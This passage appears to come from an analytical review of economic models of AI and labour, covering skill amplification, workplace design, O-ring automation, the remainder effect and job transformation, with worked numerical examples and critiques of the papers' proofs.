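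Acemoglu and colleagues analyse this case directly. They average a group's productivity gains over the tasks it already does, weighting each task by the labour it takes up. With fixed task shares, the effect on the group's wage is

$$d\ln w_g = \frac{1}{\lambda}\Big(d\ln y - (1-\lambda)\,d\ln\psi_g\Big),$$

where $d\ln\psi_g$ is the average gain. The first term is the growth of total output, which benefits every group. The second reflects the falling price of what the group produces. With $\lambda$ at 0.5, a group that becomes 10 percent more productive loses about 10 percent relative to everyone else. Acemoglu and colleagues regard values below 1 as the realistic case, and conclude that most of the benefit then goes to other workers.

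They also compare how much each technology shifts relative wages for a given gain in productivity. Leaving aside a common factor of $1/\lambda$, the shift is $1-\lambda$ for amplification and $1/\pi$ for automation, where $\pi$ is the proportional cost saving in the automated tasks. With $\lambda$ at 0.5 and a cost saving of 30 percent, the shifts are 0.5 and 3.3, so automation has nearly seven times the effect. If AI does both, a modest amount of automation may affect relative wages more than a good deal of amplification.

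A model with $\phi(D)$ can add an account of what determines the size of the multiplier. In Espinal Maya's suggested form, with a limit of 2 and a rate of 1, tripling the stock of AI from one unit to three makes people only about 20 percent more productive. The standard model can take the multiplier at either level of AI as given, but it cannot predict one from the other. Testing the prediction would require data on firms with different amounts of AI, since a single measured gain fits both models equally well. Espinal Maya's account still explains little, because it assumes both the limit and the rate.

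### A reduction proved by theorem

*Organizing Intelligence* (Imas, Koh and Legg, 2026) shows what it takes to establish such a claim. In its model, people and AI agents join firms. A firm's output depends on its members' skills at various tasks and on how well they coordinate, which determines whether output per worker rises or falls as the firm grows.

To recover the task-based model, Imas and colleagues switch coordination off and also assume that workers and machines divide their time among tasks and that each firm assigns this time as productively as possible. The extra assumptions are needed because each worker in their basic version applies all of his or her skills at once. With constant returns to scale, this is equivalent to everyone spending equal time on every task, whereas people in a task-based model specialise.

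The proof works by merging and splitting firms. If all firms merge, everyone can keep doing the same tasks, so output cannot fall. An efficient firm can also split into smaller copies of itself without losing output. The boundaries between firms therefore don't affect the lowest cost of producing a given quantity, so the economy with firms has the same costs as the task-based economy without them. Both economies then produce the same output and assign tasks in the same way. Wages are also the same whenever some machines are in use.

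Without machines, the two models can give different wages, but only at a limited number of output levels (at most $2^K$ with $K$ types of worker). In one example, people do all the work because the first machine would not quite pay for itself. The task-based model gives a wage of 0.33, while the model with firms allows any wage from 0.20, which people could earn outside the industry, to 0.42, at which the first machine would break even.

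Because the reduction is exact, Imas and colleagues can identify what coordination adds. With one type of worker, and under some technical conditions, firms stop employing people when

$$\max_d \frac{y^H_d}{y^M_d} + \left(y^H_* - y^M_*\right)\ln(1+m^*) \le \frac{\underline{w}}{r}.$$

The first term is the productivity of people relative to machines at the task $d$ where people compare best. In the second term, $y^H_*$ and $y^M_*$ measure how well people and machines coordinate, and $m^*$ is the best size for a firm that uses only machines. The right side is the lowest wage people will accept, divided by the cost of renting a machine. With constant returns, the second term disappears and the task-based condition remains.

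In the numerical example, AI is twice as productive as people at every task, and the lowest acceptable wage is 0.6 of the cost of a machine. The task-based model predicts that nobody has a job, because a person produces half as much as a machine but costs at least 0.6 as much. With only the coordination term added, firms keep employing people until AI's coordination score reaches about 0.88, compared with 0.95 for people.

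## What determines how strongly AI amplifies a skill?

Two firms can buy the same AI system and get very different results from it. The function $\phi(D)$ does not allow for this, because it makes the multiplier depend only on how much AI a firm has. Espinal Maya therefore makes the multiplier endogenous, meaning that it results from choices made inside the model. The firm now also chooses, at a cost, how to organise work around the AI:

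$$\phi(D,W) = \phi_0(D)\cdot g(W,H^A).$$

Here $\phi_0(D)$ is the old function, which gives the technology's potential. $W$ describes workplace design, and the design multiplier $g$ scales that potential up or down.

### Workplace design as a choice

$W$ has five parts:

- **AI interface:** whether workers can see the reasons for a recommendation and override it.
- **Decision authority:** whether the person doing the job may act on the AI's advice or has to pass it to a supervisor.
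- **Task orchestration:** how the firm divides each piece of work between people and AI.
- **Learning loops:** whether workers' corrections improve the AI, and whether workers learn from using it.
- **Psychosocial environment:** stress, autonomy, surveillance and the sense that the work is worth doing.

Espinal Maya argues that decision authority is the main obstacle for firms, partly on the grounds that few researchers have studied it. Of the 120 papers in the accompanying literature review, 14 deal with decision authority and 87 with the psychosocial environment. But a shortage of studies is not evidence that firms lack decision authority, and the model treats all five parts alike. Task orchestration has been studied even less, with only four papers.

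The design multiplier equals 1 at a neutral, automation-centred design and is lower at worse ones. Improving any part of the design raises $g$, though by less each time. Most of the paper's results depend on the assumption that better design and augmentable skill are complements, so the same improvement raises $g$ by more where workers have more augmentable skill. This assumption is plausible, since authority to overrule the AI is of little use to someone who can't tell when it is wrong.

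It also conflicts with two of the others. Espinal Maya sets $g$ to a fixed value $g_0$ at the worst design and to 1 at the neutral one. If both values hold at every level of skill, moving from the worst design to the neutral one raises $g$ by the same amount for every workforce, but complementarity requires a larger rise for a more skilled workforce. The simplest repair is to fix only the value at the neutral design. More skilled workforces then gain more from good design and lose more from bad design.

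The paper's definition of human-centric design has a different fault, which is that every design meets it. The definition requires $\phi$ to rise with every part of $W$, and the model assumes that $\phi$ always does. Even a design in which workers may only carry out what the AI recommends qualifies. The proofs rely on a more useful criterion, that every part of the design is better than at the neutral point.

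### Can bad design turn amplification into a loss?

With one unit of AI and the values used earlier, $\phi_0$ is 1.63. If $g$ is 0.5, then $\phi$ is 0.82, so the skill that AI is supposed to amplify has a multiplier below 1.

AI does not cause this, however. Without AI, $\phi_0$ is 1 and $\phi$ is 0.5, so adopting AI still makes the firm's workers more productive. In this formula, more AI raises the multiplier under every design. This fits poorly with an experiment Espinal Maya cites in support of the model, in which consultants did worse on some tasks with AI than without it. The formula also means that $\phi$ no longer equals 1 without AI, so $g$ partly measures how well the firm is run in general.

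A different formula, which is not in the paper, would avoid both problems:

$$\phi(D,W) = 1 + \big(\phi_0(D)-1\big)\,g(W,H^A),$$

with $g$ negative under the worst designs. Without AI, the multiplier is 1 whatever the design. With one unit of AI and $g$ at $-0.5$, it is 0.68, and this time the AI has lowered it. In the formula for software, however, the separate $D$ still makes augmentable skill worthless without AI. Only a version without that $D$ would allow AI to leave workers less productive than they were before.

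### The extra term in the marginal product

Making $g$ depend on $H^A$ also changes the comparison between the two mental skills. Software is now

$$S = H^C + \phi_0(D)\,g(W,H^A)\,D\,H^A.$$

One more unit of augmentable skill adds to software directly, and it also changes the multiplier on all the augmentable skill that the firm already has. Differentiating with respect to $H^A$ and dividing by the marginal product of routine skill gives

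$$\frac{\partial Y/\partial H^A}{\partial Y/\partial H^C} = \phi_0(D)\,D\left(g + H^A\frac{\partial g}{\partial H^A}\right).$$

Espinal Maya does not derive the second term in the brackets. To see its size, take a made-up design multiplier with a single part,

$$g = 1 + H^A\left(\sqrt{W}-1\right),$$

which equals 1 at the neutral design $W=1$ and satisfies the complementarity assumption. Let $H^A$ be 0.4 and $D$ be 1.

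| Design | $g$ | Multiplier $\phi$ | Ratio of marginal products |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor ($W = 0.25$) | 0.8 | 1.31 | 0.98 |
| Neutral ($W = 1$) | 1.0 | 1.63 | 1.63 |
| Good ($W = 4$) | 1.4 | 2.28 | 2.94 |

Without the extra term, the last two columns would be identical. Under the good design, the term raises the ratio from 2.28 to 2.94. Under the poor design, the term is negative, and the ratio falls just below 1 even though the multiplier is 1.31. Measuring how much AI amplifies a skill is therefore not enough to tell whether the skill has the higher marginal product.

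In the paper's appendix, $H^A$ is the average skill of the firm's workers, which affects who gains from the extra term. A new recruit of average skill leaves the average unchanged and adds only the direct amount. A recruit of above-average skill raises the multiplier for everyone, and one of below-average skill lowers it. In a large firm with the good design, someone with 50 percent more skill than average adds 64 percent more than an average colleague, compared with 50 percent more from the direct effect alone. Someone with half the average skill adds 64 percent less. These differences cancel out across the workforce, so the extra term widens pay gaps within the firm without changing the total wage bill.

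### When does better design pay?

A firm improves its design for as long as the gain exceeds the cost. For part $k$ of the design, it stops where

$$P\,F_S\,\phi_0(D)\,\frac{\partial g}{\partial W_k}\,L^A H^A D = c_k'(W_k),$$

where $P$ is the price of output, $F_S$ the marginal product of software, $L^A$ the number of workers who use augmentable skill and $c_k'$ the cost of a little more of part $k$. The left side is zero when nobody has any augmentable skill. Espinal Maya shows that it rises with $H^A$ and concludes that there is a threshold $\theta^*$. If augmentable skill makes up a larger share of the firm's mental skill than $\theta^*$, the most profitable design is better than neutral in every part. Well below the threshold, the firm does best with a worse design, so advice to make every workplace human-centric would cost some firms money.

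The threshold varies across firms. In an example with the same made-up multiplier, one unit of augmentable skill per worker is worth 100,000 dollars a year to the firm, and a unit of better design costs 8,000 dollars at the neutral point. Better design pays once $H^A$ exceeds 0.4. If workers also have 0.6 units of routine skill, the threshold share is 40 percent. A firm with four times as many workers and the same design cost needs an $H^A$ of only 0.2, which is a share of 25 percent. Large firms can spread the cost of a better interface over more people, so they may find it worthwhile even when their workers have less augmentable skill.

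The proof also assumes that the gain from better design grows without limit as skill does, but $F_S$ falls as software becomes abundant. If the firm's hardware is fixed and the elasticity between hardware and software is below 1, the gain rises at first and then shrinks towards zero. There may then be an upper threshold as well, or the gain may never reach the cost. The assumption is more plausible for a firm that can add machines and manual workers as its software grows.

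Another proposition is that firms invest too little in design because workers take their new skills to other employers, competitors copy good ideas, and public health services bear some of the cost of stress. The first reason is weaker than the others because workers who expect to leave with valuable skills may accept lower pay while they learn them, and so bear part of the cost themselves.

### Why similar firms might end up far apart

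Skill changes over time, and Espinal Maya lets the design of the workplace affect how it changes:

$$\frac{dH^A}{dt} = \beta(W)\,I - \delta(W)\,H^A.$$

$I$ is investment in education, $\beta$ is the rate at which it turns into skill, and $\delta$ is the rate at which skill fades. Better design raises $\beta$ and lowers $\delta$. The firm keeps moving towards the most profitable design for its current workforce. According to the paper, it ends up in one of two stable positions. In the "automation trap", low skill makes good design unprofitable, and poor design keeps skill low. In the "augmentation regime", good design and high skill sustain each other.

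The appendix is meant to prove that both positions always exist. It defines a curve that shows whether skill would rise or fall from each level, and argues that this curve starts above zero, falls, rises and falls again. It concludes that the curve must cross zero three times, at two stable points and an unstable one between them. But a curve of that shape crosses zero only once if its first dip stays above zero, or if it falls below zero and never climbs back above it.

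A constructed example with two designs illustrates the conditions required for the result. Under the poor design, workers gain 0.02 units of skill a year and lose 10 percent of their existing skill, so skill settles at 0.2. Under the good design, they gain 0.04 units and lose 5 percent, so it settles at 0.8. The firm uses the good design whenever skill is above a threshold.

| Threshold for good design | Firm that starts at 0.3 ends at | Firm that starts at 0.5 ends at |
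|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

All three rows satisfy the assumptions about $\beta$ and $\delta$, but only the middle one has a trap that a firm can avoid by starting with more skill. Espinal Maya recommends a temporary "big push", such as a large training programme. If training raises the first firm's skill from 0.3 to 0.45, the benefit is permanent in the middle row. With a threshold of 0.9, the benefit wears off, and with a threshold of 0.1, the firm would have reached 0.8 without the training.

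### What the Colombian survey can show

The paper uses data from a survey of 6,799 Colombian manufacturers in 2019 and 2020. The published tables give averages by industry, so the main regression has only 44 observations. Espinal Maya uses a management score as a proxy for workplace design. The score combines the shares of firms that track performance indicators, set production targets, pay bonuses and promote on merit. The proxy for AI is spending on technology and innovation per worker, and the proxy for augmentable skill is the share of workers with degrees. The outcome is the share of firms that innovate.

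Technology spending is more positively associated with innovation in industries with better management. The coefficient on the interaction between management and technology spending is 0.30, with a standard error of 0.10. Espinal Maya interprets this as technology having a 30 percent larger effect where management is good, but the coefficient is not a percentage. Combined with the other estimates, it implies that in the best-managed quarter of industries, doubling technology spending is associated with an increase of about 3 percentage points in the share of firms that innovate. In the worst-managed quarter, it is associated with a fall of about the same size, and in an industry with average management, with almost no change. For 18 service industries, the interaction is smaller and too imprecisely estimated to distinguish from zero.

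This is some evidence that management and technology in general were complements before generative AI. The regression does not interact management with skill, so it does not test the model's key assumption that better design raises the multiplier more for skilled workers. It also provides no evidence about wages. The management score is a doubtful proxy for design, since a firm can set targets and pay bonuses while leaving every decision to supervisors.

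The data don't support the idea of two stable outcomes either. Espinal Maya suggests that the benefits of better management may accelerate, which would help produce a trap, but the share of innovating firms rises almost linearly with the management score. From the worst-managed quarter of industries to the best, the share goes from 17 to 25, 30 and 37 percent. Those steps are rises of 8.2, 7.5 and 7.5 percentage points for each tenth of a point on the score.

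### Which parts of judgement does a tool amplify?

The model of workplace design treats augmentable skill as a single ability. *The Economics of Bicycles for the Mind* (Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, 2025) divides a worker's ability into three kinds and finds that a tool affects each differently. In the paper's model, a worker improves a piece of work, such as a product design, one step at a time. Opportunity judgement is the ability to notice what could be better. Implementation skill is the ability to carry out the improvement. Payoff judgement is the ability to make good use of the result, as when a doctor knows which treatment a diagnosis calls for.

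A worker who has noticed an opportunity chooses how much effort $e$ to put in, and can expect to gain

$$M = p(se;\theta)\,\alpha\Delta - c(e;\theta).$$

The probability of success is $p$, implementation skill is $s$, tool quality is $\theta$ and the cost of effort is $c$. A success is worth $\Delta$, but only if the worker knows how to use it, which happens with probability $\alpha$. A better tool makes success more likely or lowers the cost of effort, but also makes extra effort less worthwhile. People with a better tool therefore put in less effort but gain more from each opportunity.

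**Opportunity judgement always complements the tool.** Someone who sees a next step half the time can expect one opportunity before running out of ideas, whereas someone who sees it three quarters of the time can expect three. If a tool doubles the gain from each opportunity from 1 to 2, the first worker's expected gain rises from 1 to 2 and the second's from 3 to 6. The gap between them doubles, but the second worker still produces three times as much as the first. This result assumes that the tool does not find opportunities itself. If an AI system suggested the next step to both workers equally well, the first worker's disadvantage would disappear.

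**Payoff judgement complements the tool only if the tool makes success more likely.** Knowing the right treatments becomes more valuable to a doctor when a diagnostic tool makes the final diagnosis more accurate, but less valuable if doctors rely on the tool so heavily that accuracy falls.

**The tool replaces implementation skill** under a condition that most natural versions of the model satisfy. The less of this skill people have, the more the tool helps them.

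Agrawal and colleagues combine these effects to predict that inequality first falls as tools improve, because the tool makes up for weak implementation, and later rises, because it magnifies differences in judgement. Their calculations use a specific form in which the gain from each opportunity is

$$M = \frac{\alpha^2\Delta^2 s}{4} + \frac{\theta}{s}.$$

This formula has a flaw that matters for the prediction. When the tool is good enough, the formula implies negative effort and credits the worker for effort below zero. The following example compares two workers with the same judgement ($\alpha = 0.2$ and $\Delta = 10$) but implementation skills of 0.5 and 1.

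| Tool quality $\theta$ | Less skilled, by the formula | Less skilled, with effort at least zero | More skilled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 0.25 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.25 |
| 0.5 | 1.50 | 1.41 | 1.50 |
| 1 | 2.50 | 2.00 | 2.00 |

The formula implies that the gap closes and then reopens with the less skilled worker ahead, which makes no sense. If effort cannot fall below zero, the gap closes and stays closed. So when workers differ only in implementation skill, the later rise in inequality comes entirely from the formula allowing negative effort. Inequality can still rise later if workers also differ in opportunity judgement, which is the case for which Agrawal and colleagues offer an economic reason.

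They also argue that better tools make full automation less attractive, because a person with a good tool is harder to outperform. This argument assumes that the tool improves while the automated system stays the same. An advance in AI will often improve both, and the argument does not show which improves more.

### The supply of people who can use AI

How much a tool adds to the economy also depends on how many people can use it and where they work. *Enhancing Worker Productivity Without Automating Tasks* (Agrawal, McHale and Oettl, 2026) studies this with two task-based models. Both leave out capital, so AI can help workers but never takes over a task.

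In their first model, using AI requires special expertise, and progress in AI makes that expertise effective in more tasks. They find that a larger supply of experts increases the productivity gain from better AI and reduces the harm to wage equality. An invented economy shows how this can happen. Spending is the same on every task, anyone can do any task by hand, and an expert with AI is three times as productive wherever AI works. Output without AI is 1.

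| Experts, share of workers | Tasks where AI works | Output | Expert's wage relative to others |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20% | 1.19 | 2.25 |
| 10% | 40% | 1.20 | 3.00 |
| 40% | 20% | 1.25 | 1.00 |
| 40% | 40% | 1.55 | 1.00 |

When experts are scarce, doubling the range of tasks AI can do raises output by less than 1 percent. The experts can cover only a quarter of all tasks before their wage reaches three times that of other workers. At that wage, doing the remaining tasks by hand costs no more than using AI, so most of the new technology goes unused, and the experts' wage premium grows. With four times as many experts, the same advance raises output by 25 percent and creates no premium. A high premium for AI expertise can therefore result from a shortage of experts, even when the technology adds little to output.

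### Thinly staffed and crowded tasks

The second model of Agrawal and colleagues concerns skills other than AI expertise. In it, AI tools change which tasks workers can do with their existing skills, and workers move to the best-paid task open to them. Productivity is especially sensitive to tasks that very few people do, while wage inequality depends on how many workers crowd into a narrow set of tasks.

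To see why, imagine an economy with 1,000 workers and ten essential tasks. Output is proportional to the geometric mean of the numbers of workers in each task, which corresponds to an elasticity $\lambda$ of 1. Each task then receives a tenth of all income, which the people who do it share equally. The last column gives the variance of the logarithm of wages, a standard measure of inequality that is zero when everyone earns the same.

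| Workers in one task | Workers in each of the other nine | Output | Wage inequality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 1,000 | 0 |
| 1 | 111 | 693 | 0.02 |
| 10 | 110 | 865 | 0.06 |
| 50 | 106 | 980 | 0.03 |
| 500 | 56 | 692 | 1.21 |

Output falls by about 31 percent whether a task has one worker or 500, but the effects on inequality are very different. When the task has one worker, that worker earns 111 times as much as each of the other 999, who all earn the same. When it has 500, those workers each earn a ninth of what workers in the other half of the workforce earn.

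A tool that lets nine more people do the thinly staffed task raises output by 25 percent. Moving nine people out of the crowded task and spreading them over the other nine tasks raises it by 1.4 percent. A tool's value therefore depends heavily on which tasks it opens up, even if it helps each user equally.

The middle rows of the table illustrate another finding of Agrawal and colleagues, that productivity and inequality need not move together. As the tool lets more people into the thinly staffed task, output keeps rising. Inequality first increases, because ten people instead of one now earn far more than the rest, and then falls as their advantage shrinks.

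How much a bottleneck reduces output depends on how easily other tasks can make up for it. With $\lambda$ at 2, leaving one task to a single worker would reduce the same economy's output by 8 percent instead of 31 percent.

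## When AI takes over part of a job, do the skills used in the rest become more valuable?

In the models so far, AI amplifies a skill by helping with the tasks that use it. A skill can also become more valuable when AI takes over a different task in the same job. For example, a lawyer who uses software to read contracts has more time to plan a negotiation, even if the software doesn't help with the planning.

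The argument is older than language models. *Artificial Intelligence and work* (2022), a review of social-science research, quotes a 2015 version by Autor. He argued that most work needs several inputs that can't replace each other, so when machines improve some of them, the others usually become more valuable. Autor drew on a 1993 model by the economist Michael Kremer, in which a failure at any step ruins the whole product. Kremer named the model after the O-ring, the rubber seal whose failure led to the loss of the space shuttle Challenger.

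### Two tasks whose qualities multiply

Gans and Goldfarb (2026), in *O-Ring Automation*, apply Kremer's idea to a worker who divides a fixed amount of time among several tasks. More time on a task raises its quality, and the qualities multiply to give output. A constructed example with two tasks shows how this works. The worker has skill $a$ at the first task and skill $b$ at the second, and spends a fraction $t_1$ of the day on one and $t_2$ on the other:

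$$Y = (a\,t_1)(b\,t_2).$$

Output is highest when the worker spends half the day on each task, which gives $ab/4$. Now suppose a machine does the second task at quality $q$. The worker spends the whole day on the first task, and output becomes $aq$.

Automation changes the marginal product of skill $a$ from $b/4$ to $q$. This is a gain if $q$ is above $b/4$, which is also the condition for automation to raise output. The marginal product of skill $b$ falls from $a/4$ to zero. With both skills at 8, each has a marginal product of 2 before automation, so skill $a$ gains if $q$ is above 2.

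| Machine at the second task | Output | Marginal product of $a$ | Marginal product of $b$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16 | 2 | 2 |
| Quality 1 | 8 | 1 | 0 |
| Quality 2 | 16 | 2 | 0 |
| Quality 3 | 24 | 3 | 0 |
| Quality 4 | 32 | 4 | 0 |

Without a machine, the worker does each task at quality 4. A machine of quality 3 is worse, but it still raises output by half because the worker now does the first task at quality 8. Gans and Goldfarb call this the focus mechanism.

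If this machine rents for 8, it pays for itself only when its quality is above 3. A positive rent makes firms more selective, so in this example any machine worth renting also raises the marginal product of skill $a$.

The worker's productivity per hour at the first task has not changed, so no $\psi$ has risen in the task production equation, and $\phi$ is still 1. Gans points out in *The Last Ten Per Cent* (2026), an essay for general readers, that the focus mechanism can look like augmentation at the level of an occupation even though it starts with automation.

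The change may not be clear in wage data either. Suppose the worker keeps all output after paying any rent for the machine. Before automation, a worker with 10 percent more of skill $a$ earns 10 percent more. If the machine is free, the gap is still 10 percent after automation, though it is larger in dollars. If a machine of quality 4 rents for 8, the gap rises to 13 percent, because the more skilled worker produces more but pays the same rent. Economists usually estimate returns to skill in percentages, so they could miss much of the gain.

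### Ten tasks, and machines that arrive in pairs

Alex Imas and a co-author, in *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, set out the general case. A worker with skill $a$ spreads $h$ hours over $n$ tasks and reaches quality $ah/n$ at each. When machines of quality $\theta$ take over $k$ of them, output changes from

$$\left(\frac{ah}{n}\right)^{n} \quad\text{to}\quad \theta^{k}\left(\frac{ah}{n-k}\right)^{n-k}.$$

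Rearranging shows that output rises when

$$\theta > \frac{ah}{n}\left(\frac{n-k}{n}\right)^{\frac{n-k}{k}}.$$

For a job with ten tasks, the machine has to reach 39 percent of the worker's former quality if it takes over one task, 50 percent if it takes over five, and 77 percent if it takes over nine. If it takes over all ten, it has to match the worker's former quality, since the worker has no tasks left on which to spend the extra time.

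In May 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, suggested that if AI automates 90 percent of a job, people will spend their time on the other 10 percent. In this model, the effect on output depends heavily on how well AI does its share. If machines do nine of the ten tasks at 80 percent of the worker's former quality, output rises by a third. At 70 percent, output falls by 60 percent, because the model multiplies the quality levels of the nine tasks together.

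The sizes of these effects call for some scepticism because output depends on the tenth power of working time, so a worker who could double his hours would produce 1,024 times as much. If a machine that exactly matches the worker takes over one task in ten, it frees a tenth of his time, but output rises by a factor of 2.6. Taking the tenth root of output makes it proportional to working time and reduces the gain from the machine to about 10 percent. The quality thresholds stay the same, so they are more believable than the sizes of the gains.

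In Gans and Goldfarb's model, a firm can't decide task by task whether to automate, because automating one task changes the return to automating the others. The firm may have to automate several tasks together, so adoption can jump even when machines improve smoothly.

| Machine quality | Output net of rent: no machines | One machine | Two machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 8 | 2.5 | −2.5 |
| 2.8 | 8 | 5.2 | 7.0 |
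| 2.9 | 8 | 6.1 | 10.5 |
| 3.0 | 8 | 7.0 | 14.0 |

When machine quality rises from 2.8 to 2.9, the firm goes from using no machines to using two. One machine alone would lose money at either quality, so a firm that tried a single tool and found it unprofitable could draw the wrong conclusion.

The third result is that partial automation can raise labour income, because it increases the value of the tasks that still limit output. Gans and Goldfarb base their criticism of exposure indices on this result. These indices score an occupation by the share of its tasks that AI could do or speed up. In a widely cited index from 2023, Tyna Eloundou and colleagues estimated that language models could affect at least half the tasks of 19 percent of American workers. Such indices add up tasks as if they were independent. Gans and Goldfarb argue that if the tasks are complements, forecasts based on this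 sum will overstate how many people AI displaces. Two jobs with the same score can have very different prospects. Imas and his co-author contrast management consultants, who combine seven or eight kinds of work, with long-haul truck drivers, whose job is mostly driving. Consultants have the higher exposure score, but automating driving alone could end the truck driver's job.

### Demand, and the last task

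A higher marginal product may not raise pay, because the price of the product may fall. In the two-task example, the marginal product of skill $a$ is output divided by $a$, so the monetary value of that marginal product rises only if revenue does. Suppose every firm adopts a machine of quality 3 and keeps its workers. Output rises by 50 percent. If customers buy 0.8 percent more for each 1 percent fall in price, firms have to cut the price by about 40 percent to sell it all, and the skill loses 10 percent of its value. Imas and his co-author similarly argue that as workers become more productive, firms may hire more of them if demand responds more than proportionately to price, but need fewer if it responds less.

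Pay becomes harder to predict as a job nears full automation. Imas and his co-author argue that firms have the strongest incentive to automate the last human task in a job, because they save the whole wage only once that task is automated. Gans adds that pay may change before then, because a firm with a credible alternative to the worker has a stronger bargaining position.

The two-task example can show both effects. Suppose the machine at the second task has quality 4, and a machine for the first task becomes available at the same rent of 8. The worker, now full-time at the first task, reaches quality 8. Without the new machine, a firm would pay the worker at most 24. If the new machine has quality 6, the maximum falls to 16. If it has quality 9, the maximum falls to 4, and the firm would pay that much only because hiring the worker saves the rent on the new machine.

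Now suppose the machine at the second task improves from quality 4 to 5. The most a firm would pay rises from 16 to 18 in the first case but falls from 4 to 3 in the second case. Better automation of the second task helps the worker only if the worker is better than the machine at the remaining task.

### The remainder effect

Bessen, Denk and Meng (2022) studied the same question in *The Remainder Effect*, using data from before generative AI. They give the example of bank tellers, whose sales and communication skills mattered more once cash machines handled much of the cash.

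They start from Acemoglu and Restrepo's task model and add Kremer's idea of quality. Of $N$ tasks, machines do the first $I$ perfectly and people do the rest imperfectly. Output is

$$Y = A(I)\,K^{\alpha}L^{1-\alpha}\prod_{i=1}^{N} q_i, \qquad \alpha = \frac{I}{N},$$

where $K$ is capital, $L$ is labour, $A(I)$ is productivity and $q_i$, between 0 and 1, is the quality of task $i$. Better work requires more training, and pay has to cover its cost. When productivity rises, good work on the human tasks adds more to output, so firms want workers with more skill. Bessen and colleagues call this the remainder effect. When automation takes over one more task, their formula for the wage is

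$$\Delta\ln W \approx -\frac{1}{N-I} + \Delta\ln A + (N-I)\,\eta\,\Delta\ln A - \ln q_I,$$

where $\eta$ is the percentage rise in quality when productivity rises by 1 percent. The first term is the loss from having fewer tasks for people to do. The second is the gain in productivity, the third is the remainder effect, and the last is the gain from replacing an imperfect person with a perfect machine.

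Suppose people are left with five tasks, productivity rises by 12 percent, $\eta$ is 0.1 and the machine's better quality adds 5 percent. The terms are then −20, 12, 6 and 5 percent, so the wage rises by 3 percent. Without the 6 percent from the remainder effect, it would fall by 3 percent. Bessen and colleagues conclude from such calculations that even modest innovations may raise wages.

However, this conclusion depends on a step that doesn't hold in the model. The calculation of $\eta$ holds the number of workers on each task fixed, but automation spreads the same workers over fewer tasks, and every worker on a task must have the higher skill. The model's own conditions for maximizing profit imply that $\theta\,h'(q)\,q = NW$, where $\theta\,h'(q)$ is the cost of training a worker to do slightly better work. The left side grows with quality, so quality rises only if the wage does. In the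 example, the other three terms add up to a fall of 3 percent, so quality falls too and the wage ends up about 5.5 percent lower. In this model, the remainder effect enlarges any change in wages but cannot turn a fall into a rise.

The evidence does not depend on that formula. Bessen and colleagues used American job advertisements from January 2014 to June 2019, which mention 16,050 different skills. They looked for quarters in which the share of a firm's advertisements seeking software developers jumped above its average for the previous year, and took these jumps as signs that the firm was building a large new system. They found 5,759 jumps, and in 81 percent of them the firm also wanted skills connected with automation, such as software that manages orders and supplies. They then compared firms that had just had a jump with firms that would have one later, leaving out advertisements for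 computing jobs.

After a jump, firms offered 8.7 percent more pay for jobs with the same occupation, education and experience, and asked for about 4 percent more skills. Pay offers rose for routine and nonroutine office jobs and for routine manual jobs, but did not clearly rise for nonroutine manual jobs. Firms also advertised fewer routine manual jobs and fewer jobs that didn't need a degree.

This fits the theory, and jumps in the hiring of engineers and technicians had no similar effect. But firms choose when to invest in software, and something else may have changed at the same time. Bessen and colleagues checked for changes of chief executive, takeovers, sales growth and tight labour markets, and none explained the result. A harder problem is telling whether skill premiums rose, because firms were asking for more skill as well as offering more pay. The 8.7 percent may reflect better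 recruits, without any change in what a given skill earns.

### Why two people in the same job can fare differently

Job advertisements also say little about the people who already hold the jobs. Freund and Mann (2025), in *Job Transformation, Specialization, and the Labor Market Effects of AI*, model how automation affects them. In their model an occupation is a bundle of tasks, and a worker has to do all the tasks in it that machines don't do. Each worker has a different set of skills and chooses an occupation partly for its pay. The wage of worker $i$ in occupation $o$ is

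$$\ln w_{i,o} = \mu_o + \sum_{\tau} A_{o,\tau}\,s_{i,\tau} + \varepsilon_i,$$

where $s_{i,\tau}$ is the worker's skill at task $\tau$, in logarithms, and $A_{o,\tau}$ is the share of working time that the occupation devotes to it. The term $\mu_o$ is common to everyone in the occupation, and $\varepsilon_i$ is chance.

When a machine takes over a task, workers spread the freed time over their other tasks in proportion to the time each already takes. Freund and Mann (2026), in slides on a later version, describe an occupation with four tasks that take 20, 40, 10 and 30 percent of a worker's time. Once a machine does the first, the other three take 50, 12.5 and 37.5 percent. Two made-up workers in this occupation start with the same pay.

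| | Skill at the automated task | Skill at each other task | Weighted skill before | Weighted skill after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First worker | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Second worker | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.7 |

The first worker's pay falls by about 10 percent and the second's rises by about 10 percent, before any change in $\mu_o$. Each effect equals the automated task's share of time, 0.2, multiplied by the gap between the worker's skill at the other tasks and at the automated one. So the remaining skills earn a higher return, but a worker gains only if they are better at the remaining tasks than at the automated one.

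Nobody observes these skills directly, so Freund and Mann infer them from pay and from the jobs people choose. Suppose that software engineers only write code, while economists write code and reports. If someone has held both jobs, Freund and Mann can infer coding skill from that person's pay as an engineer, and then writing skill from their pay as an economist. They can infer less about someone who has only been an economist, but the choice suggests that the person's coding wasn't good enough to make engineering more attractive. They apply this reasoning to a survey that has followed a group of Americans since 1979, and estimate how skills vary and are correlated across workers.

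The paper sorts about 19,000 task descriptions into 38 kinds of task and uses a language model to estimate how much time each occupation spends on each kind. One kind takes more than half the time in only 2 percent of occupations. This matters to the argument because a worker whose job consists of a single task has no other task to move to when that task is automated.

They then assumed that language models take over the share of each kind of task that Eloundou and colleagues had rated as fully automatable, which is mostly information processing. In the 2025 version, clerks who were especially good at this work leave for their next-best occupation and take a large pay cut. Clerks who were better with customers or at coordination stay and gain. The largest gains go to people who had avoided these jobs because they were poor at processing information, and who now move into them.

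That version holds the prices of what each occupation produces fixed, while the 2026 version lets them adjust and gets somewhat different results. In Freund and Mann's summary, workers on average gain from moderate exposure to AI and lose from high exposure. People tend to choose jobs that suit them. In a job with little exposure, AI usually leaves them the tasks they are best at, but in a highly exposed job it often takes those tasks away. Freund and Mann report in their March 2026 slides that the largest gains and the largest losses now both occur among people who stay in highly exposed jobs. The exact ranking of winners is therefore less certain than the finding that people in the same job fare very differently.

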